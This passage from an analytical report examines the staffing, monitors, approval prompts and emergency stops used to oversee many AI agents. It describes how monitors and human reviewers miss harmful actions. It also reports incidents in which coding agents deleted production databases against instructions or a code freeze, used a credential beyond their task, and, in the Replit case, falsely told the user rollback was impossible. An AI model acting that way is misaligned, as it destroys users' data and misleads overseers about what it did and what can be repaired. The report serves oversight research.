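So a big team can work close to its limit without long waits, provided the load is steady and any reviewer can handle any flag. If only one of the 40 knows the database well enough to judge a deletion, deletions wait as long as the middle column suggests. There is also very little warning before flags arrive faster than the team can clear them and the queue keeps growing. A team of 41 can clear 1,230 flags an hour, and the company would reach that rate by adding just 25 agents.

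Errors that reviewers miss add to their workload if they also have to fix them. If reviewers miss a mistake in one review out of 500, and each mistake takes an hour to fix, the company needs another 2.4 people. Bartolucci and Vivo show that such rare, long jobs can lengthen the queue even when AI has cut the average time per task.

### When many agents raise flags at once

Suppose the company hires 44 reviewers. The average wait is then about 13 seconds, and the team can review 120 more flags an hour than the usual 1,200. A faulty update to a shared tool then causes all 1,000 agents to trip the monitor once within the same minute. The last of these flags waits about 45 minutes, and the team needs more than eight hours to clear the backlog because the usual flags keep coming. If the same 1,000 flags had arrived evenly over a day, the average wait would have risen to only about half a minute.

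A standard correction for bursty arrivals replaces the 1 in (1 + *c*²)/2 with a measure of how irregular the arrivals are. If that measure is 9, waits are five times as long at the same average load. The harm may grow even faster than the waits. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), a model of experts who handle the cases that AI passes on, assumes that each extra waiting task does at least as much harm as the one before. If so, one long backlog is worse than many short ones with the same average.

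The backlog's effect on the company depends on what happens to an action while it waits. *SARC* requires a deadline for each type of review, based on how long the action can still be undone, and refuses the action if nobody answers by then. In its worked example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to ten minutes. With that deadline, the 44 reviewers would get to about 220 of the 1,000 flagged actions, and the system would refuse the other 780 without review. Many of those would be legitimate, giving customers and suppliers reason to complain, but nothing harmful would go through by default.

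Reviewers might also respond to a backlog by checking less. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model this is rational, since every minute spent on one item delays all the others. In one of their examples, risky items become more common, the queue gets longer, and reviewers raise their threshold for checking from an error probability of about 11% to 33%. As a result, they skip more checks when errors are more common.

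Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 50 actions and then gets steadily worse. Sending 72% of a difficult set of actions to this reviewer let 22% of the dangerous ones through, while sending every action let 39% through. The result follows from the fatigue Turan assumed, and real reviewers may behave differently. But it does mean that a company can't assume more review is safer.

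### Why nearly all the alarms are false

The agents take a million actions in just under 17 hours, and on the assumptions above, ten of those are harmful. The monitor flags 9.5 of the ten on average. It also flags 1% of the 999,990 harmless actions, which is about 10,000 false alarms. Reviewers would have to check 600 false alarms an hour, enough work for 20 people, to find one harmful action roughly every 1.75 hours.

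In general, if a share *p* of actions is harmful, and the monitor flags a share *d* of those and a share *f* of the rest, then

share of alarms that are true = *pd*/(*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is tiny, the false-alarm rate *f* matters far more than the detection rate *d*. Perfect detection would add only half a true alarm per million actions, while cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold would remove 9,000 false alarms.

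Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects hackers. He imagined a small computer network that produces a million log entries a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that misses nothing would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would log more activity without attracting proportionately more intruders. That may hold for attacks on agents. But accidents probably rise roughly in line with the number of actions, so the share of true alarms would stay the same and only the workload would grow.

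Published tests of monitors can hide this problem because they contain so many attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reports that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples in eleven evaluations. One of the paper's own detectors raised 12.2 false alarms for every true one when 2% of sessions were under attack. By the formula above, about 80% of that detector's alarms would be true in a test where half the sessions were attacks. *StepShield* (2026) reports that 60% of an AI judge's alarms were true when 8.1% of cases involved a rogue agent. If only one case in 100,000 did, the same judge would raise nearly 6,000 false alarms for each true one.

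Nobody knows whether one in 100,000 actions is harmful at a real company, so these examples don't show that real monitors are hopeless. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, about 9% of the alarms in the original example would be true, and a person could reasonably check them all.

### What a second check changes

The usual remedy is to have a second, more careful monitor check whatever the first one flags. Suppose the second monitor also catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and that its errors are independent of the first monitor's. Per million actions, it passes on about nine true alarms and 100 false ones, so one alarm in 12 is true. Reviewing these alarms takes one person 13 minutes of each hour, whereas reviewing the first monitor's alarms takes 20 people. However, adding the second monitor means missing about one more harmful action per two million actions.

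That calculation assumes that the two monitors make independent errors. If both are copies of one model, they may flag the same harmless actions. If the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms, 5,000 remain and the company still needs ten reviewers. If the company instead blocks an action when either monitor flags it, the problem with shared errors is that both monitors can miss the same harmful actions. Two independent monitors that each miss 5% of harmful actions would together miss 0.25%, but two with exactly the same blind spots would still miss 5%.

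Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for a working two-stage monitor in the company's coding agent. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons about whatever the first flags. The second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of harmless actions, but raised misses from 6.6% to 17% in 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

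Both stages use the same model and nearly the same prompt, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. A company that tested each stage separately and multiplied the error rates could get a badly wrong combined error rate. Anthropic avoided this problem by measuring the two stages together.

### How much happens before a halt

At 1,000 actions a minute, the agents take 5,000 actions during a five-minute stopping delay and about 167 during a ten-second one. A single faulty agent would take only five actions in five minutes. The larger figures apply when a shared flaw affects every agent, and even then some of the actions may be harmless.

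Faulty agents may also speed up. If each sent five requests a second, the totals would be far higher unless a rate limit held them back. The token buckets below start full and refill at one permit a minute for each agent:

| Behaviour of the 1,000 agents | Actions in 10 seconds | Actions in 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pace | 167 | 5,000 |
| Runaway, no limit | 50,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Runaway, bucket of 20 permits | 20,000 | 25,000 |
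| Runaway, bucket of 2 permits | 2,000 | 7,000 |

With the larger bucket, a halt after ten seconds is hardly better than one after five minutes, because the agents have already used their saved-up permits. A company that can stop its agents quickly therefore gains more from a small bucket than from a slow refill, but one that takes hours to stop them needs the slow refill because permits keep accumulating.

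The review queue can be the longest part of the delay. If the only sign of a shared fault is a flag that sits in the queue for 45 minutes, the agents take 45,000 actions before a person sees it. Automatically halting everything at the first alarm isn't practical either, because the monitor raises ten false alarms a minute.

A circuit breaker could count alarms across all the agents instead. If false alarms are independent, 30 or more in one minute would happen by chance about once in eight years. If all 1,000 agents turned harmful, they would set off about 16 alarms a second and reach 30 in two seconds. A breaker could therefore fairly easily detect the kind of failure that overwhelms reviewers. But harmless events can also affect every agent at once, such as a software update that makes ordinary actions look strange, so the breaker would stop the agents by mistake more often than once in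 eight years.

### Whether safeguards must fall behind

Kaptein and colleagues argue that human approval does not scale by itself, because a large group of agents makes more requests than people can meaningfully review. Calculation supports this, since 45% of flagged actions would go unreviewed if the company doubled its agents and kept its 44 reviewers.

Hiring would not help for long if agent use grew exponentially. If the company's agents doubled in number every five weeks, the rate at which the median OpenAI researcher's agent use grew until June 2026, the company would need about 54,000 reviewers within a year instead of 40. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which discusses fields such as patent examination and peer review, separates safeguards that lower the amount of review from those that slow its growth. Cutting the share of flagged actions tenfold, from 2% to 0.2%, would only lower the amount,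 and the load would return to its original level after 17 weeks.

A company decides how many agents to run. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a limit on each reviewer's load. When the load exceeds that limit, the system has to slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Review can't fall behind under this rule, because the agents wait for it. But the company loses some of the speed it bought the agents for, and a competitor that skips the rule will be faster. It is unclear whether companies will accept that loss.

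Automated monitoring is the strongest objection to the argument, because each new agent can come with its own monitoring. If checking an action takes 5% of the computation needed to produce it, that share stays the same with a million agents. Most actions may not need a model to check them. Anthropic's tool skips the check for reading files and editing code inside the project, and Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, reports that only a small share of its agents' actions reach the monitoring model.

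*SARC* argues for fixed rules over a second model that approves each action, because the second model slows every step and can be as unpredictable as the agent it checks. The argument is strong for something like a payment ceiling, which a rule can check exactly, but weaker for judging whether a user really wanted 40,000 orders deleted.

People still have to review the remaining alarms. With the independent two-stage monitor, 44 reviewers who were busy 90% of the time could cover about 180,000 agents. If the number of agents doubled every five weeks, the company would reach that limit in about nine months. To go further, it would need more accurate monitors or a way of handling false alarms without people. Anthropic's tool handles them by telling the agent to find a safer approach, and calls in the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If false alarms were independent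 and hit 0.4% of actions, three in a row would happen about once in 11 days across all 1,000 agents. The actual rate would be higher, since an agent's second attempt tends to resemble its first. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the monitor's detection rate did not fall as sessions got longer, an advantage over the reviewer in Turan's simulation, who tires.

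The company could also ask for approval only when an action is irreversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. At that rate, the company's agents would need 480 approvals an hour, which is full-time work for 16 people. This greatly reduces the work of review, but that work still doubles when the number of agents doubles. The 0.8% may be a poor guide for other companies, because a model classified each call separately and about half the calls came from software engineering, where programmers can undo most changes. Agents that answer customers' emails all day would have a much higher share of irreversible actions.

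Batching saves time if ten related actions take less than ten times as long to review as one. If reviewers see the 1,200 flagged actions in batches of ten and spend five minutes on each batch, the company needs ten reviewers instead of 40. People may also pay more attention to batches. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans its coding agent proposes but only 3% of its individual requests, although plans may give them more to disagree with.

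A monitor can also work in batches. If it classifies sessions of 100 actions with the same error rates, false alarms fall from 10,000 to about 100 per million actions. But longer records may be harder to classify, and a check at the end of a session comes too late to prevent any of the actions in it.

### Which inputs need field data

A company can measure some of these inputs quite easily. It can use its logs to find how many flags arrive, how long reviews take and how bursty the load is, and it can check a sample of alarms to estimate what share are false. The harm done by an average bad action is much harder to estimate, but without that estimate nobody can tell how serious 5,000 actions before a halt would be.

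Measuring the rate of harmful actions also takes a lot of work. If one action in 100,000 is harmful, people would have to check about a million actions to find ten harmful ones. At two minutes each, that is 33,000 hours, or about 17 years of full-time work for one person. It takes less work to estimate how often a safeguard misses bad actions by planting known ones, a method that *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends for testing human reviewers. But this method covers only the failures that the testers thought of, and it doesn't measure how often agents cause harm in the first place.

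## What experiments and usage records show about human approval

Hiring more reviewers helps only if they recognise harmful actions. Whether they do depends partly on how the approval step is designed and partly on how people behave after approving many actions in a day.

### How a sound checkpoint works

Suppose the database agent tries to delete its 40,000 old orders, and the company allows such deletions if a person approves them. In Podala Narasimha's design, the gateway suspends the call and shows the reviewer the exact arguments, the reason the agent gave, who requested the work, and a dry run, which lists what the command would change without changing anything. The dry run is probably the most useful. A reviewer who sees only a command to delete orders more than two years old can't tell that some are still under warranty, but might notice if the dry run includes warranty dates.

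The approval covers one exact call. The gateway ties the approval to a hash, a short code computed from the tool's name and arguments, so an agent that changes the arguments needs a new approval. The approval also expires, which matters because the same command can do different things at different times. A command to delete orders more than two years old would have the same hash next month but would delete more orders.

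Companies differ on which actions should require human approval. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, asks for approval when it needs to leave its sandbox, use the network or run a command outside a trusted set. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the company also requires approval for unfamiliar internet addresses when its own staff use Codex. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, long asked by default before changing files or running most commands, which produced far more requests.

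Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Sixty-five per cent wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when their instructions were ambiguous. A rule can identify sensitive code fairly well, but the agent has to notice ambiguity itself.

Reviewers may not agree on which actions are risky, either. Turan had a language model label 125 agent actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. It labeled 45 actions safe when playing the cautious reviewer and 87 when playing the pragmatic one. Real people might differ less or more, but a company that lets each reviewer decide what counts as risky will probably get inconsistent answers.

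Kaptein and colleagues point out that someone also has to decide which later steps an approval covers. A manager who lets an agent read a customer's file hasn't agreed to let it email the file to someone. Anthropic examined cases where its automatic reviewer had let a dangerous action through. In most of them, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented to it, for example because the user had approved something similar earlier.

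If nobody answers a request to delete something, the safe default is to refuse it. Codex can send approval requests to an AI reviewer instead of a person, and a review that times out counts as a denial, according to Daniel Vaughan's *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (2026), a post on a personal blog. When Claude Code runs in automatic mode with no user to ask, it ends the whole process if its actions are repeatedly blocked.

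### What reviewers catch in experiments

Researchers worried about human supervisors long before AI agents existed. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while taking away the practice they need to step in. Later researchers described automation bias, people's tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking.

In 2026 Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous commands in approval prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% when the command came early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's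 automatic reviewer, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

The published counts also allow a comparison of which commands each of them missed:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both auto mode and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone, a gain of about half a percentage point. If the testers' errors had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed. They caught six, so the commands that auto mode missed were apparently also harder for people to catch.

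There are good reasons to doubt that developers do this badly at work. The testers were not risking projects of their own, and Anthropic published the result while announcing that auto mode would become the default. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid workers from Amazon's crowdsourcing site, who had no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing work close to their real jobs found much weaker bias or none. But Anthropic's planted commands were clearly dangerous, and many real mistakes would be harder to spot.

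Training seems to help as well. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made an identification before seeing an AI system's advice. Members of the general public abandoned their answer for incorrect advice in 9.0% of cases, and cadets at the US military academy at West Point did so in 3.9%. These rates are not comparable with the 86% of testers who missed Anthropic's planted command, because the participants already had their own answer to check the advice against, whereas someone facing an approval prompt usually sees the agent's proposal first. The experiment also measured only how often people followed incorrect advice, not how often they overlooked a problem the AI never mentioned.

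Careful people can also fail, because they check the wrong thing. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic programming skills six small tasks each to do with a coding agent in *Looks Fine to Me*. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect in two. Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

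They did some checking beyond the supplied checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but they examined a risk specific to the task in only 40. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but they misread it in five of those. In one task, for example, the agent wrote billing code that ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal the error, but a charge followed by an equal refund left a balance that should have been zero.

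The six beginner programmers fixed 17% of the hidden defects and the seven advanced ones fixed 57%, although groups this small give only a rough idea of the gap. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so a company that assigns reviews to whoever uses agents most may be choosing the wrong people.

Vigilance also seems to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up, reviewers of a mostly reliable agent are likely to miss hidden defects, since nearly every action they see follows a success. Feedback may help. After participants saw the results of their first three tasks, their success rate with hidden defects rose from 28% to 51%, though practice could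 explain part of the improvement.

### Rare errors, explanations and time pressure

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports experiments in which people missed a larger share of targets as the targets became rarer. In one condition where 10% of items were targets, individuals missed more than half of them. The company's reviewers would face a similar proportion, since only one alarm in 12 would be true even after a second monitor had removed most of the false alarms.

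Adding reviewers didn't fix the problem in that condition. If three reviewers each miss 40% of targets independently, a majority vote misses 35%. But if each misses 55%, the vote misses 57%, which is worse than a single reviewer. The company would do better to hold an action if any one reviewer objects, though this would cause more false alarms.

Another idea is to show people less of the AI's advice. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives* (2025) describes a randomised experiment on clinical cases in which the AI withheld some of its predictions from some participants. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but people missed more true cases. Checkpoints could have a similar problem if reviewers treat the absence of a warning as a sign of safety.

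Having the agent explain itself doesn't reliably prevent automation bias. The nine studies that found this bias all came from research on AI systems that explain their output. An agent's explanation may also mislead a reviewer. Anthropic removes the agent's messages from what its automatic reviewer sees, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. When the company left in both those messages and the results of the agent's tool calls, the reviewer was worse at catching actions that users hadn't authorised. Human reviewers might react differently, but a company could reasonably show them the dry run before the agent's reason.

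The evidence on time pressure is thinner. Dissanayake and colleagues didn't vary the time available in their experiment. They did interview 12 regular AI users beforehand. Some said that when rushed they cared more about finishing than about how the AI had produced its output, and one said that when busy they might not even notice they had stopped checking. In the experiment, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of that difference is the time it takes to fix a defect, so it doesn't show that a longer deadline would have helped.

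### What users of coding agents do

Usage records show that Claude Code users approve almost all permission prompts. Anthropic first reported an approval rate of 93%, then 97% in August 2026. The increase could mean that the agent's requests became more sensible or that users became less careful.

Many users also set up their tools to skip approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any command that starts with the name of a programming language, which lets an agent do nearly anything by writing a program and running it. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar rules at OpenAI, where a sizeable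 minority of staff let Codex run every command beginning with "python". Asking for approval too often can therefore protect less than asking rarely.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. It does not say how many users or sessions this figure covers. The figure also measures interruptions rather than safety, since a sandbox that let the agent do too much could reduce prompts by the same amount.

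Trębacz and colleagues give a more detailed breakdown from OpenAI, which they describe as illustrative. Of 10,000 Codex actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would have interrupted a person, but an AI reviewer handled them and approved 713. After the seven denials, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three, so people had to answer three requests instead of 720. If the company's agents behaved like this without an AI reviewer, 7.2% of their actions would need a person's approval, compared with the 2% assumed in the staffing estimate.

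Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions manually but interrupt the agent more often, according to Anthropic's usage records from late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions that share was above 40%. Over roughly the same range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. A turn is the stretch of work between a user message and the agent's next stop.

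Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from checking each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That may be right, but an interruption is a weaker safeguard than an approval because it comes after the agent has begun to act. A user who interrupts the company's database agent after ten seconds may already be too late. Most interruptions are also not about danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

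People also check less when the work is harder to follow. Among tool calls by Anthropic's business customers, 87% of those on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% of those on highly complex tasks. Claude Code partly makes up for this by asking questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but this helps only when the agent detects its own uncertainty.

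Outside coding products, many systems still stop for people quite often. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems by Pan and colleagues, which found that 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. An agent that took one step a minute and stopped every ten steps would give a person a chance to notice a problem every ten minutes, but 1,000 such agents would need 6,000 interventions an hour, which few companies could staff.

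### Reviewing the code that agents write

A developer who supervises a coding agent needs to approve its actions as well as review its code, because a command that deletes data or reads a password may leave no trace in the finished code. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more generally that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch agents' errors, so people need to supervise agents while they work.

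In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But developers who looked at diffs (line-by-line comparisons of the old and new code) approved several risky types of action more carefully. This supports showing reviewers exactly what an action would change.

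Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (December 2025) wrote that the volume of code from autonomous systems quickly exceeds what people can thoroughly oversee, and OpenAI trained an AI reviewer to help. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up. About half had trouble spotting problems in code that looked plausible, and only 20% kept or checked logs of what their agents had done.

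Agents can reduce a developer's total work and still make supervision tiring. In the same survey, 83% said that agents reduced their workload, but 63% found at least half of the ten listed supervision tasks very or extremely demanding. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and the researchers discarded nearly two thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly because people finished suspiciously fast. For these reasons, the exact percentages may not hold for developers in general.

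The amount of review also depends on how well a company can tell which work needs it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but only 29.6% of the other's. For a company with 1,000 tasks a day, that difference is 96 extra reviews a day.

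### Inattention or well-placed trust

A 97% approval rate doesn't show whether people click without reading or read every request and find nearly all of them fine, because harmful requests are probably too rare to affect the rate. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and people reject nothing else, perfect reviewers would approve 99.9% of prompts, and reviewers who catch only 13.6% of the harmful ones would approve 99.99%. Anthropic's two published figures differ by four percentage points, more than 40 times the gap between those two groups of reviewers.

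A reviewer can approve almost every request and still check carefully. OpenAI's AI reviewer approved about 99% of real requests but denied 90% of synthetic cases in which an agent went too far, for instance by weakening security or doing something irreversible. Claude Code's users also reject plans far more often than single requests, so at least some of them read what they approve.

Other evidence weakens the case that developers skip close review only where it is safe. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers of safety-critical systems reported more approvals without close review than other developers for six of seven types of action, even though they have more at stake. Of those who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, against 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents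 and approve more carelessly, but the link remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers seemed somewhat more cautious about the most sensitive requests, since 21% often approved access to passwords and other secrets without close review, compared with 36% for internet access and outside services.

Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was as severe as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so some may have kept manual approval because their work was riskier. These figures therefore can't show that manual approval is less safe, but they do show that serious actions get past it.

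Both readings can be true. Most requests are harmless, so trusting a typical one is reasonable, but people may still miss most of the few harmful ones. I expect developers to do better on their own projects than Anthropic's paid testers did, but they would have to do several times better before manual approval alone offered much protection.

Planting errors in ordinary work would distinguish between the readings. A company could occasionally replace the text of a real request with that of a dangerous one, block the command whatever the reviewer decides, and record the decision. It would also need to include harmless requests that look alarming, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) used a similar method for AI-generated data labels, planting four types of error at chosen positions so the researchers knew the right answers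 in advance.

The planted errors have to be rare, or reviewers will start to expect them. About 400 would be enough to estimate the catch rate to within five percentage points. At 1,200 reviews an hour, the company would reach that number in two weeks by planting one error in every 1,000 requests. It could then compare catch rates at the start and end of a shift, or for requests with and without a dry run.

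The companies' records cannot replace such a test. An approval rate doesn't show how long anyone looked at a request or whether the approved action later caused harm. Anthropic sees only its own models' traffic, and it can't see whether a business customer has someone review an agent's work later. Most of the records come from programming. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell the automatic reviewers that their figures favour.

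Records of manual approval are already becoming dated. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans have started in auto mode unless the user chose another default. Future approval rates will increasingly be based on decisions by people who chose to keep the prompts, and on requests that an AI reviewer passed on to a user.

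## What failures and emergency stops in running systems show

Coding agents have deleted live databases in at least two well-documented cases, much as the agent in the example deletes its 40,000 orders. Companies have also had to stop large automated systems quickly in share trading and driverless taxi services. For each case, it helps to ask what the system could reach, what went wrong, how long the failure lasted, what ended it, what people recovered and what the company changed.

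### Deleted databases at Replit and PocketOS

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was building software with Replit's AI agent in what NDTV describes as a 12-day experiment. The agent worked in the development environment but also had access to the production database. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, a period in which nothing is supposed to change, but the freeze was only an instruction and no software enforced it. The agent deleted the production data anyway, and Tom's Hardware quotes its later statement that it had violated explicit instructions.

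The agent then falsely told Lemkin that rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin reported on 18 July that the rollback had worked. An agent that has just made a serious mistake is an unreliable source of advice on how to repair it, and a user who believed this one might have given up on data that still existed.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied publicly two days later. According to Fortune (2025), the company began separating development and production databases automatically, improved its rollback system and worked on a planning-only mode in which the agent can't change live code. Separating the databases is probably the most important change, because the same mistake would destroy only test data.

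In the 2026 case, the backups seemed to be lost too. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which sells booking software to car-rental firms, described the failure in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. On 24 April, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran into a credential problem during a routine task in the staging environment. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data, using a token it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token for managing web domains and didn't know it could also delete volumes. The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless a user asked for them.

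A single request deleted the production database in nine seconds. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the deletion had already finished. More than 30 hours later, Crane still didn't know whether Railway could recover the data. He restored a three-month-old backup and spent Saturday helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while people arrived to collect cars that the system had no record of.

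Railway did recover the whole database, according to Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company's own account. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and Railway also keeps separate copies at another site in case of disaster. But for more than a day the customer had no way of knowing that the data had survived, and backups it couldn't find were of little use in running its business.

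Railway already had a safeguard against this kind of mistake. A person who deleted a volume through the website's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. But when a program sent the same command through the API, the interface that software uses, Railway deleted the volume immediately. The safeguard therefore didn't cover agents, even though a person might at least hesitate before deleting a volume. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published on 1 May, a week after the deletion, extends the 48-hour delay to the API.

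The gap had already affected another customer, who lost a volume on 13 April, 11 days before PocketOS did, and asked for help in *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated. The thread doesn't establish that an agent caused the earlier loss, but it shows that someone at Railway knew the two routes differed.

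Crane and Railway disagree about whether a token's powers can be limited. Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers, but Abdelwahab lists narrower types, including one limited to a single project. Abdelwahab also concedes that the broadest type was the easiest to choose when creating a token. By Railway's account, then, customers could apply least privilege, but they had to know to request a narrower token.

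### An outage at Amazon, and a dispute about its cause

In December 2025 a coding agent interrupted one of Amazon's cloud services. Reuters, summarising a Financial Times report of February 2026, says that engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own agent, change a system that customers used. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. That time includes any rebuilding, so stopping the agent may have taken much less time.

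Amazon responded that the event affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. The company blamed misconfigured access controls and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or with a person typing commands.

In both accounts, the agent could do more than its task needed and nobody else checked the change. According to the newspaper's report, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees said that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as their operators. The engineers also didn't require a second person's approval, which they normally would have. Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that this engineer had broader permissions than expected.

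As Amazon says, a person with the same permissions could have caused the same outage. But a second person would usually have reviewed such a serious change first, and that check was missing when an agent did the work. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

The parties also disagree about a second incident. The Decoder quotes a senior employee who told the Financial Times that there had been at least two outages and called them "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon says the claim that a second event affected its cloud business is entirely false. But according to the newspaper, Amazon said the second incident did not affect a customer-facing service, which suggests that an incident did occur and that the dispute is about how much it mattered.

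### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A kill switch would not have saved the PocketOS database, because nine seconds is too short for a person to react. Knight Capital, an American share-trading firm, had 45 minutes to react. Its system was conventional trading software, but a company running many fast agents could fail in a similar way.

On 1 August 2012, a faulty installation of new code left Knight Capital's order router unable to detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more to the market. According to UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*, a copy of the regulator's announcement, the router sent more than four million orders in the first 45 minutes of trading while trying to fill 212 customer orders. That is about 1,500 orders a second.

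By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it would have to buy back, according to the official order that Courthouse News quotes. Rollback was little help because the trades were with other firms. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million for each minute the fault ran.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Knight's systems had sent staff 97 automated emails about the error before the market opened. Nobody acted on them that day. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, so they were closer to an emailed log than a working monitor.

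Knight also had a tool that tracked its financial risk. As Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains, the firm had not linked the tool to the system that placed orders, so passing a capital threshold didn't stop trading. Technicians tried to find the fault before stopping the router, which is natural when a stop is costly, but at 1,500 orders a second the router sent another 90,000 orders for every minute they spent looking.

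A crude circuit breaker could have acted much sooner, without any information about the bug. Routers legitimately split a large order into many small ones, so suppose Knight had allowed an average of 100 market orders for each customer order. The limit for 212 customer orders would have been 21,200, which the router would have reached in about 14 seconds at its average rate.

The SEC's market-access rule, adopted in 2010 and in effect from 2011, already required controls of this sort. According to Mondaq's summary, firms with direct market access must have controls for mistaken orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. In October 2013, Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the first case the SEC brought under the rule, about 2.6% of what the failure had already cost it. One lesson the law firm WilmerHale draws in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5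 Violations with SEC* is that firms should have controls to halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

Knight had both a legal duty and a large financial incentive to install proper controls, yet it started the trading day with no connection between its risk monitor and its orders. This suggests that such duties and incentives are not always enough. But we can't tell from one failure how many firms installed proper controls because of the rule and avoided a similar loss.

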